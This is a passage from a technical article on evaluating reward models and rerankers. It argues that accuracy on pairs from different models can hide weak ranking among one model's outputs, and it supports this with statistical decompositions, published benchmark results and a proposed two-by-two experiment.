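On benchmarks, the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. The original data has both more generators and a judge, so either could explain the difference. Curci and colleagues therefore also pooled generators without a judge. One version used seven of the models from the earlier experiments, ranked by size. Another used nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and labelled the output from the higher tier as better. The table gives the average change in points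 across seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Seven generators, ranked by size | Nine generators, ranked by benchmarks | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Averaged over the four trained models, the gain is 0.42 points with single pairs, 0.65 with seven generators, 1.01 with nine and 2.54 with the judge. Pooling nine generators closes a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and the judged data. Diversity alone may not explain that improvement, because the nine-generator version also changed the models and the ranking rule. The seven-generator version kept the size rule and gained only 0.23 points over single pairs.

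Even after pooling, the generator's identity still determines the label in these datasets. In the nine-generator version, a top-tier model always wins and a bottom-tier model always loses, so a scorer that could recognise all nine models could predict every label. Pooling only makes this harder to learn, since no single habit is enough to tell winners from losers.

These experiments trained generators rather than rerankers, so they are indirect evidence about selection. Geng and colleagues also got much larger gains from single pairs, so single pairs don't always give poor results.

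### Why an easy cue crowds out harder ones

A scorer could in principle learn both the generators' habits and how to judge quality. The training loss makes this difficult, because a pair has less influence on training as the gap between its two scores grows. Once a scorer has learned from headings and stock phrases to put the larger model's output 5 points ahead, the pair has about one seventy-fifth of the influence it had when the scores were equal. Detecting a heading is much easier to learn than checking a calculation, so the scorer will probably learn to detect headings first, and the pair will then have little influence left to teach it to check calculations.

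*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures whose brightness had been altered so that it alone identified the animal. The network classified altered pictures perfectly, including ones outside the training set, but failed on ordinary pictures. The altered pictures still showed whiskers and the animals' shapes, but the network had not learned to use them.

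*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for a simplified network with two classes and two features whose learning is linked. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the paper's example with points on a plane, a slight shift made the two classes separable by a narrow margin using horizontal position alone, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training and common remedies such as dropout did not help, but penalising large outputs did, because it held back the dominant feature.

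Size labels add a further problem because some of them favour the worse output. Suppose the larger model always uses headings, the smaller one never does, and the larger model's output is better in 80% of pairs. A simple scorer gives an output points for having headings and points for being the better of the two. Without the points for headings, training would settle on 1.39 points for quality, the logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2. With them, the points for headings keep growing and the points for quality settle at 0.69, half as many. Because headings predict every label correctly, the largest remaining losses come from pairs in which the smaller model's output is better, and those pairs push the points for quality down.

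In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of rapid saturation in language models. When they used DPO to train models to prefer GPT-4o's responses to the models' own, the loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. The loss fell slowly when both responses came from the model being trained and a reward model picked the better one. A linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but they overlapped in the same-model pairs.

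The pairs were meant to train models to refuse harmful requests, and the GPT-4o pairs worked much worse for this than the same-model pairs. In similar data that used responses from an existing dataset instead of GPT-4o's, neither matching the average lengths nor removing formatting marks solved the problem. The useful cues apparently included more than length and formatting.

A weak cue does less damage. If one model uses headings in 70% of its responses and the other in 30%, headings give no help in 42% of pairs and point to the wrong model in 9%. The loss on those pairs stays high, so training still pushes the scorer to learn other features. Crowding out should be worst when the cues together separate the two models almost completely, and milder when the models are hard to tell apart, as with the two sizes of Llama 3.1.

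### When people supply the labels

Labels from human annotators do not necessarily stop a scorer from learning to recognise the generator instead of the quality. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which annotators watch a video and choose the more accurate of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The audit covered 1,625 pairs from seven generators, and each pair came from two different generators.

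Yang and colleagues built a logistic regression whose only inputs were the lengths of two video descriptions and the names of their generators. It achieved a weighted F1 of 65.8 out of 100. Judges with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the annotators' choices, scored 66.5 given the descriptions and 66.8 given video frames and sound as well. The judges did not receive the generators' names, but they could have inferred them from the writing, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the right generator 99.5% of the time.

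To check that a generator's identity mattered, Yang and colleagues shuffled the generators' names relative to the labels and retrained a probe that used only the names. The probe's score fell from 65.5 to 47.3.

The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always picking the description from the generator with the higher win rate matched the annotators' choice on 66% of pairs. In the other 552 pairs, the annotator preferred the description from the generator with the lower win rate. The fine-tuned judges still picked the higher-win-rate generator in 59% to 80% of these pairs, depending on the judge, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

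Part of this is a selection effect, because the 552 pairs are by definition the ones where the win rates mislead, and an unsure judge should reasonably lean towards the generator that is usually better. Each label also came from a single annotator, so some of the exceptions are probably mistakes. But a judge that assessed the individual descriptions well would have been right on most of these pairs, and the best fine-tuned judge was right on about 41%. When Yang and colleagues trained a text-only scorer while suppressing its dependence on length and win rates, its score dropped to 50.5, close to chance. They acknowledge that this may have removed real differences in quality along with the style.

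EmoPrefer contains no pairs of descriptions from the same generator, so the audit could not measure within-model accuracy. The 552 exceptions are the closest substitute, but generator identity points to the wrong description in those pairs, rather than being uninformative as it would be in a same-model pair.

### What such a cue does among one model's outputs

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of difference that a preference pair can contain. The generator-level delta is the difference in capability between the two models, and the sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the two outputs. When both outputs come from the same model, the generator-level delta is zero, so a reranker has to detect the sample-level delta.

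Some cues will be the same in all of one model's outputs. If every candidate opens with the same phrase, the phrase adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking depends on whatever else the scorer has learned. Sun and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt were more alike when they came from the same chat model, with an average word overlap of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for responses from different models.

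Other cues vary between samples from the same model. If a model uses a heading 70% of the time on a given prompt, 42% of sample pairs will have a heading in exactly one of the two answers. The scorer then scores that answer higher because it looks more like the larger model's work. This helps only if the model's answers with headings also tend to be better than those without.

The effect can be large even for an ideal scorer. Suppose again that the larger model is correct 60% of the time and the smaller one 32%, and that five cues each occur in 70% of the larger model's outputs and 30% of the smaller one's, independently of correctness and of each other. The density-ratio formula then gives each cue 1.69 points and correctness 1.16. The table compares the ideal scorer with one that has learned only the cues, counting ties as half.

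| | Rates the larger model's output higher | Picks the correct output, cross-model pairs | Picks the correct output, pairs from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues and correctness | 92% | 76% | 64% |
| Cues only | 90% | 71% | 50% |

The last two columns cover only pairs with one correct and one wrong output. The first scorer recognises correctness perfectly, but a single extra cue outweighs correctness in its score, and two outputs from the larger model have the same number of cues only 27% of the time. The second scorer has no information about correctness but still picks the correct output in 71% of the cross-model pairs, because the larger model usually wrote it.

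## Why high overall accuracy can hide weak ranking within one model, and how to test for it

In the last example, the scorer that had learned only stylistic cues would get 71% on cross-model pairs, although it cannot rank the larger model's own outputs at all. Any test that pools outputs from several models has this weakness, because the result depends both on how well the scorer separates the models and on how well it ranks each model's outputs, while best-of-N needs only the ranking.

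### Splitting quality and score

Take one prompt and a pool of outputs from several models. The quality q of an output is the average quality of the model that wrote it plus the output's own deviation from that average, and its score s splits in the same way. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. By the law of total covariance,

Cov(q, s) = Cov(model's average q, model's average s) + average over models of Cov(q, s) within the model

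In best-of-N, all the candidates share one model's averages, so the between-model term cannot affect the choice.

Suppose two models each write half of the outputs. The first model's outputs average +1 in both quality and reranker score, and the second's average −1 in both. Within each model, quality and score both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.1. The between-model covariance is 1, and the within-model covariance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Quality and score each have a total variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the overall correlation is 1.025 / 1.25 = 0.82.

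Almost all of the overall figure comes from the gap between the models. If the within-model correlation were zero, the overall figure would still be 0.80. At a within-model correlation of −0.5, the scorer would tend to pick the worse of two outputs from the same model, but the overall figure would still be 0.70.

### What best-of-N gains

If quality and score follow normal distributions within a model, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the model's average has an expected quality ρσz above average. Here ρ is the within-model correlation and σ is the within-model standard deviation of quality. The best of N scores lies on average m_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. Therefore

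expected gain from best-of-N = ρ × σ × m_N

The value of m_N is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. With sixteen candidates, the scorer in the example gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.09, while a perfect scorer (ρ = 1) gains 0.88. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, points out that under these assumptions recovery equals ρ for any number of candidates. A scorer with an overall correlation of 0.82 can therefore have a recovery of 10%.

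### Range restriction

A reranker inevitably loses some accuracy when all the candidates come from one model, because their quality varies less than that of candidates from several models, and smaller differences are harder to detect. The correlation between the reranker's scores and quality falls as a result, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

In *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model correctly ordered 87.64% of candidate pairs with relevance grades of 5 and 1, but only about 61% of pairs with adjacent grades. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that human experts agreed less with each other, and automatic evaluators agreed less with the experts, when the systems being compared were close in quality.

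A low correlation within one model therefore does not by itself show that a scorer has learned shortcuts. Suppose the score in the two-model example were just quality plus random noise, with equal noise for both models. If there were enough noise to make the overall correlation 0.82, the correlation within each model would be 0.54. Range restriction can explain a fall from 0.82 to 0.54, but not a fall to 0.1. The table compares these two scorers, assuming normal distributions.

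| | Overall correlation | Correct on cross-model pairs | Correct on same-model pairs | Gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recognises the model | 0.82 | 99.5% | 53% | 0.09 |
| Measures quality with noise | 0.82 | 94% | 68% | 0.48 |

The scorer that mostly identifies which model wrote a candidate is more accurate on cross-model pairs, but its gain from selection is less than a fifth of the other scorer's. A developer who chose by cross-model accuracy would therefore pick the scorer with the smaller gain.

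Formulas can correct a correlation for range restriction, but they depend on assumptions about the unrestricted data. *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of programming exams, found a correlation of 0.57 between two measures of students' code on one exercise and 0.02 on another, where most students had full marks on one of the measures. It applied no correction because the data could not support the assumptions. Measuring accuracy directly on same-model pairs avoids the need for a correction.

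### Accuracy splits in the same way

A similar formula holds for AUROC, here the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both outputs belong to the same group. Bulut groups outputs by problem, but the formula is equally true of outputs grouped by model.

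Bulut tested the claim that the first few tokens of a model's reasoning reveal whether the answer will be right. A close reconstruction of one published predictor had an overall AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496, which is no better than chance. The predictor had apparently learned which problems were easy.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in five reasoning models. It tests whether a model's certainty, meaning how strongly it favours its most likely next tokens, predicts correct answers. One measure of certainty had an average AUROC of 0.799 over all answers but 0.583 among answers to the same question. About 99% of the correct–wrong pairs came from different questions, so the overall figure hardly depended on the same-question pairs. For one of the models,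 a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the two figures were 0.763 and 0.498.

A scorer can have a high overall AUROC even if it ranks the answers to each question no better than chance. Suppose two questions have ten answers each, with nine correct answers to the first and one to the second. If every answer to the first question scores 1 and every answer to the second scores 0, the AUROC is 0.9 overall but 0.5 within each question. Similarly, if the ten-answer sets come from a strong and a weak model instead, a scorer that scores answers only by which model wrote them can have an AUROC of 0.9 overall and 0.5 within each model.

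### Landesberg's study

To measure the effect on selection, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Two of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt (its standing instructions), and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Landesberg measured quality using the reference score the dataset included for each answer.

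GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% interval: 18.9% to 23.3%).

Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's scores. Given these shares, the law of total covariance implies that differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

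GPT-5 also used only about 20 different values, so it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Landesberg therefore tried pairwise judging, showing GPT-5 two answers together and asking which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of these pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which raised both recovery figures. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 almost always made a choice in pairwise judging, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

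The improvement disappeared when the judge chose among four answers by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was 12.3% from pairwise comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores. With GPT-5, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was also almost four times as high as in the main study, so the absolute figures can't be compared with that study's.

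Landesberg repeated the main analysis with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is always within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the formula predicts, but the formula is not reliable enough to replace measurement. In another test, with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2%.

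Rescaling the scores with an increasing function cannot solve the problem, because it leaves their order unchanged. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges this way, their overall correlation rose by 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

### From prompts to models

Landesberg's study is indirect evidence about rerankers trained on size labels, because its main split is between prompts rather than models and its judges were general-purpose language models. With many prompts and several models, the covariance has three parts: between prompts, between models answering the same prompt, and between samples from the same model for the same prompt. Only the last part affects best-of-N selection from a single model.

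Comparing answers to the same prompt removes score differences between prompts, which are arbitrary for a scorer trained on pairs, but it leaves score differences between models. Landesberg's candidates come mostly from different policies (a policy here is a model with its system prompt), so the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 still partly reflects differences between policies.

One part of the study shows how an easily recognised source can inflate test scores. Each prompt also had a fifth, deliberately bad answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Including these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, its accuracy on pairs without ties from 67.6% to 88.2%, and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although its ranking of the other four answers did not improve. Recovery is therefore also misleading when the candidates in the test are easier to tell apart than those in actual use.

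Landesberg also ran a small pilot on a single model. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four new answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The correlation was 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts. GPT-4.1-mini gave tied scores to 69.4% of pairs. It picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and recovery was 2.2%.

This is the same task as best-of-N in practice, but 24 prompts are too few for a firm estimate. The main study's margin of error was about 2.2 points with 5,000 prompts. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so 24 prompts would give one of about 32 points. The pilot's true recovery could be zero or about a third.

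### How to test a scorer for one model

A test for best-of-N should use samples from the model that will generate the candidates, with the same system prompt, temperature and number of candidates as in actual use. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar reason for using best-of-N to measure a model's ability to judge its own answers. Best-of-N tests whether the model can tell apart answers to the same question, whereas accuracy over all answers also depends on its ability to recognise hard questions.

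The samples then need trustworthy quality labels. Program tests and exact answers are best where they exist. Otherwise, people can compare the outputs. Random labelling errors pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a scorer with a true accuracy of 70% will appear to have 66%. Errors caused by the same stylistic cues that influence the scorer are worse, because they can make it look more accurate than it is. A language model labeller should therefore first be checked against human judgments on same-model pairs.

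Only mixed prompts, those with at least one good and one bad candidate, give information about ranking. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a verifier on 3,483 mixed prompts from Countdown and 472 from GSM8K, with 32 samples per prompt. On Countdown, the error rate was 24.7% when taking the most common answer and 3.1% when choosing with the verifier. On GSM8K, the verifier was right on 76.5% of the mixed prompts and the most common answer on 75.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 472 prompts.

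Dropping the prompts without mixed outcomes does not change recovery if you average before dividing, because no selection method can gain or lose on them. It does change the pass rate, so the results should include the number of prompts dropped, which can be large. In Hu's experiment on GPQA-Diamond, where the five answers usually agreed, at most one prompt in eight could have had mixed outcomes.

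### What to report

Within-model accuracy counts a tied pair as half right. The average can weight every pair equally or every prompt equally, and the choice affects the result because prompts supply different numbers of pairs. A prompt with 16 good and 16 bad samples supplies 256 good–bad pairs, while one with 31 good samples and one bad supplies 31. For the measure of certainty described above, Zhou and colleagues got 0.583 when weighting pairs equally and 0.615 when weighting prompts equally.

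The share of tied scores also belongs in the report, because accuracy on untied pairs can look good when most pairs are tied. Trained rerankers seldom give exact ties, but they can give very different scores to equally good outputs. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model scoring answers to a request for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

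Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure separately how often a reward model ranks a better output higher and how often it gives equally good outputs the same score, within a chosen tolerance. Scoring equally good outputs differently doesn't hurt best-of-N, since choosing either one gives an equally good result. It can hurt reinforcement learning, because the model being trained may learn to optimize for score differences that don't reflect quality.

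Testing also needs to measure recovery, the share of the possible accuracy gain that a reranker achieves, at the intended number of candidates. Even a reranker with high pairwise accuracy can miss much of that gain. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 samples for each of 512 GSM8K questions from one model, which was right 20.9% of the time. Perfect selection raised accuracy to 77.2%, but selection with a verifier that had 10% of its verdicts flipped reached only 53.1%, or 57% of the possible gain.

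If 10% of a verifier's verdicts are flipped independently, its within-model accuracy is 90%, counting ties as half. But on a question with two correct samples and thirty wrong ones, it accepts on average 1.8 correct samples and 3 wrong ones, so a random choice among the accepted samples is usually wrong. With 30% of verdicts flipped, within-model accuracy is 70% and recovery falls to about 14%.

Each figure also needs a confidence interval that treats the prompt as the unit of data. The bootstrap is a standard way to get one. It draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the candidates for each prompt together, and recomputes the figure. Landesberg did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual pairs would make the interval far too narrow, because 500 prompts can supply 128,000 pairs, but pairs from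 the same prompt aren't independent. Judging by Landesberg's interval, a best-of-4 test needs roughly 1,000 prompts to estimate recovery to within five points.

### A baseline that sees only length and style

To estimate how much of a scorer's accuracy could come from surface features, a developer can train a simple classifier on the same size-labelled pairs, using only features such as length, headings, lists and bold text. The developer then tests both on the same pairs. If they are equally accurate on same-model pairs, the test gives no evidence that the scorer can do more than length and style allow. To calculate a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, the developer should resample the prompts and compare both on each resample.

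*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* includes a verifier that checks only an answer's format. Selecting answers with this verifier gave the right answer 21.3% of the time, about the same as the 20.9% from choosing at random. On other tasks, style may be related to quality, and then a format-only verifier will do better than chance.

A scorer can beat this baseline without judging quality, because word choice can also reveal who wrote a text. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their model could recognise individual human writers by their style and predict which of them tended to write flawed answers. For cross-model pairs, a second baseline uses only the generators' names. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that such a baseline predicts 74.1% to 78.2% of human preferences in several video benchmarks. On same-model pairs its accuracy is exactly 50%, because both candidates have the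 same generator name and every pair is a tie.

### An experiment that would measure the failure directly

A two-by-two experiment would test two scorers on both cross-model and same-model pairs. One scorer is trained on cross-model pairs labelled by model size, and the other on same-model pairs with trusted quality labels. Both start from the same language model and train on the same prompts and the same number of pairs. All the test pairs have trusted quality labels.

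| | Test on cross-model pairs | Test on same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Train on size-labelled cross-model pairs | How good the scorer looks in the usual test | How well it will rank candidates in best-of-N |
| Train on same-model pairs with quality labels | Whether ranking within a model carries over to pairs across models | What a scorer can achieve on these candidates |

Comparing the two scorers on one set of same-model pairs keeps the difficulty equal for both. The size-trained scorer's drop in accuracy from cross-model to same-model pairs would not be enough evidence, because range restriction can lower any scorer's accuracy on same-model pairs. If the size-trained scorer does well on cross-model pairs but clearly worse than the other scorer on same-model pairs, its training has failed to transfer. If both do poorly on same-model pairs, the candidates may be too similar to rank.

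The two scorers differ in both their labels and their training pairs, so a third scorer should be trained on the same cross-model pairs, but with trusted labels instead of size labels. If it ranks same-model pairs well, the size labels are the problem. If it does as badly as the size-trained scorer, the problem is training on outputs from different models.

The two generators should come from the same family. Curci and colleagues built their single-pair datasets this way because parameter count reliably predicts benchmark performance within a family. The same-model tests should cover each generator separately. In the earlier four-output example, the ideal size-trained scorer ranked the smaller model's outputs well but ranked the larger model's no better than chance. A similar gap in the experiment would support the density-ratio explanation, although it could also arise if the smaller model's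 mistakes were easier to spot.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early, related design: training a discriminator to tell human text from a language model's text, then using it to rank the model's samples by how human they look. As with size labels, the training label records only where the text came from. But the two sources were people and a model, and unlike a size-trained reranker's usual candidates, the samples to be ranked came from the less desirable source. So even a good result there would leave the top-right cell of the table empty.

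## What scorers achieve when candidates come from one generator

No published study appears to have tested a reranker trained to separate model sizes on candidates from a single model. But several have tested scorers on both coarse differences between generators and fine differences among one generator's outputs. Most of those scorers learned from human preferences or a language model's judgements, so the results are only indirect evidence about scorers trained to separate model sizes.

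### Swapped generators and edited videos

*IsoVRBench*, which researchers at the University of Washington and Meta published in October 2026, contains 8,000 pairs of short video clips. In each pair, one clip comes from a 14-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan, and the other is a worse counterpart made in one of eight ways. Three of these replace the generator with a smaller one, of 5 or 1.3 billion parameters, so the labels on those pairs in effect reflect model size. The other five keep the generator and damage one property. For example, one cuts the clip into six segments and reorders them, and another regenerates the motion between fixed frames.

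The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a scorer preferred the intended clip, counting ties as wrong. Chance is 50%. The human figures come from 45 pairs of each kind.

| | 5B generator | 1.3B generator | Regenerated motion | Fewer refinement steps | Stuttering frames | Reordered frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 89.6 | 79.4 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 54.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
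| VideoScore v1 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 39.8 | 49.5 |
| VideoReward | 77.9 | 64.9 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 60.8 |
| Humans | 98 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 93 | 100 |

VideoReward was trained on human preferences between videos, and PickScore on people's choices between images. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, to score eight frames from each clip. Across all nine reward models in the study, median accuracy was 82.4% on the 5B swap and 47.7% on reordered frames. Excluding ties, the medians were 83.9% and 53.1%.

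PickScore rates each frame separately, so it could not detect a change of order however it was trained, and it scored 45.0% on reordered frames. But it came first of eleven scorers on the generator swaps, which suggests that still frames are enough to recognise a weaker generator. VideoReward came first on reordered frames and eighth on the swaps. Excluding LiFT, which scored below chance on everything, the correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.40, too weak to distinguish from zero with ten scorers.

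Some fine differences were easy to detect. VideoReward was right on 84.7% of the pairs with regenerated motion, more than on either generator swap in the table. On clips made with 8 refinement steps instead of 50, VideoScore came within four points of the human raters. Accuracy also depended on the size of the difference. With 16 steps, which does less damage than 8, eight of the nine reward models lost between 7.4 and 14.2 points.

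These edits create differences unlike those between ordinary samples. A generator does not normally produce a clip with its segments out of order, and two real samples for one prompt differ in many ways at once, some better and some worse. The reordering test also used the 1,000 clips with the most motion, so that the damage would be visible. The results therefore show differences that scorers miss, but they do not measure within-model accuracy on best-of-N candidates.

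The usual video benchmarks would not have revealed these weaknesses. On three of them, predicting human preferences from the generators' names alone was right about three-quarters of the time. This was more accurate than VideoReward on each benchmark, even though VideoReward takes the clips as input. The best reward models beat the name-based predictions on two of the three, by 80.8% to 74.1% on GenAI-Bench and by only 77.5% to 77.4% on VideoGen-RewardBench. However, GenAI-Bench ranked the nine reward models in exactly the same order as the 5B swap did.

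VideoReward may also have learned which generators tend to win. On a benchmark with four generators, it favoured the two from its training data more often than people did, and the other two less often. With only four generators, that pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

### Training on pairs that share a generator

The same researchers trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on 160,000 pairs made in the eight ways. It has the same architecture and size as VideoReward but used no human preference labels. On new prompts, it was right on 84.9% of the reordered clips, compared with 60.8% for VideoReward. A scorer of this kind can therefore learn to detect order if it is trained on pairs that require it. The comparison favours IsoVRM-Q2, because the test pairs contain the same kinds of damage as its training pairs.

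Three-eighths of those training pairs were generator swaps. When the researchers left them out, accuracy on three benchmarks of human preferences fell only slightly (from 71.5% to 69.6%, 67.9% to 66.3%, and 61.2% to 60.7%). These benchmarks compare videos from different generators, so training within one generator mostly carried over to pairs across generators. The researchers did not report the opposite test, training only on the swaps and testing on the edits, which would be better evidence about size labels.

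They did use the reward models on one generator's outputs when they trained the 5B generator by reinforcement learning. The reward model scored groups of eight videos that the generator had made for the same prompt. VideoReward had been more accurate than IsoVRM-Q2 on all three of those human-preference benchmarks, but people preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 judgements. This would be expected if accuracy across generators were a poor guide to selection within one, but the judgements covered only 80 prompts and the margin could be chance.

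### Early language benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used benchmark for language reward models, relied heavily on coarse differences between responses. Of the 358 pairs in its chat section, 290 compared a stronger model with a weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca or Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct reference solutions and a language model wrote the wrong answers, so a scorer could do well by recognising human writing.

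Leading reward models scored between 97% and 99% on the chat section. FsfairX, a classifier built on Llama 3, scored 99.4% there but 65.1% on a harder chat section, which included answers of similar quality and answers to a subtly different question.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected that pairs from unequal models let a scorer succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. They took most of their pairs from GPT-4o alone. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect, so these are ordinary same-model pairs. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers. They then wrote each answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one.

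FsfairX scored 61.3% on these chat pairs, 63.2% on mathematics and 54.8% on code. The twenty best reward models scored between 51.4% and 71.4% on mathematics and between 49.6% and 59.4% on code.

The fall from 99.4% to 61.3% overstates the effect of using a single generator, because some comparisons were designed so that the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. FsfairX's accuracy, averaged over all subjects, was 86.5% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 71.3% when the styles matched and 43.3% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. The errors in the chat pairs were also subtle, which makes them harder to detect whichever model wrote the answers.

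Range restriction would lower every scorer's accuracy but wouldn't necessarily change their ranking, which also changed here. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, had the lowest chat score in Lambert and colleagues' top twenty (81.6%) but the highest in Liu and colleagues' (78.6%). Its style preferences may explain this, since it was more accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one (69.4%) than when the correct answer was (57.5%).

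### Ranking models and ranking one model's answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that separates the two abilities more cleanly. One part has 16,038 human choices between answers from twenty different models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 samples from one of four models. The researchers generally dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

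Given pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from the same model, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct one 69% of the time on average, with 79% on mathematics and 59% on hard science questions. A baseline that always picks the longer answer was right 46% of the time overall and 31% on one set of programming problems. Picking the shorter program there would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, more often than all but one of the fifteen reward models and language-model judges compared.

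The researchers then tested whether nine public reward models were useful for choosing among one model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama to prefer the answer that the reward model scored highest to another from the same set. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained copies without knowing which was which. Llama's Arena score before this training was 1178.

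| Reward model | Agreement with people on the ranking of 20 models | Accuracy, cross-model pairs | Accuracy, same-model pairs | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.93 | 67% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.91 | 65% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.76 | 62% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.69 | 59% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.89 | 61% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.88 | 62% | 61% | 1176 |
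| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.95 | 57% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.76 | 61% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.86 | 59% | 61% | 1172 |

The first column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the reward model puts the twenty models in the same order as people do. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the highest of the nine reward models, 0.95, but it was the least accurate on individual pairs and did not improve Llama. OffsetBias-8B was the worst at ranking the models but raised Llama's score by 22 points. Across the nine, the Arena score correlates at about −0.05 with agreement with people's ranking, 0.71 with accuracy on cross-model pairs and 0.60 with accuracy on same-model pairs.

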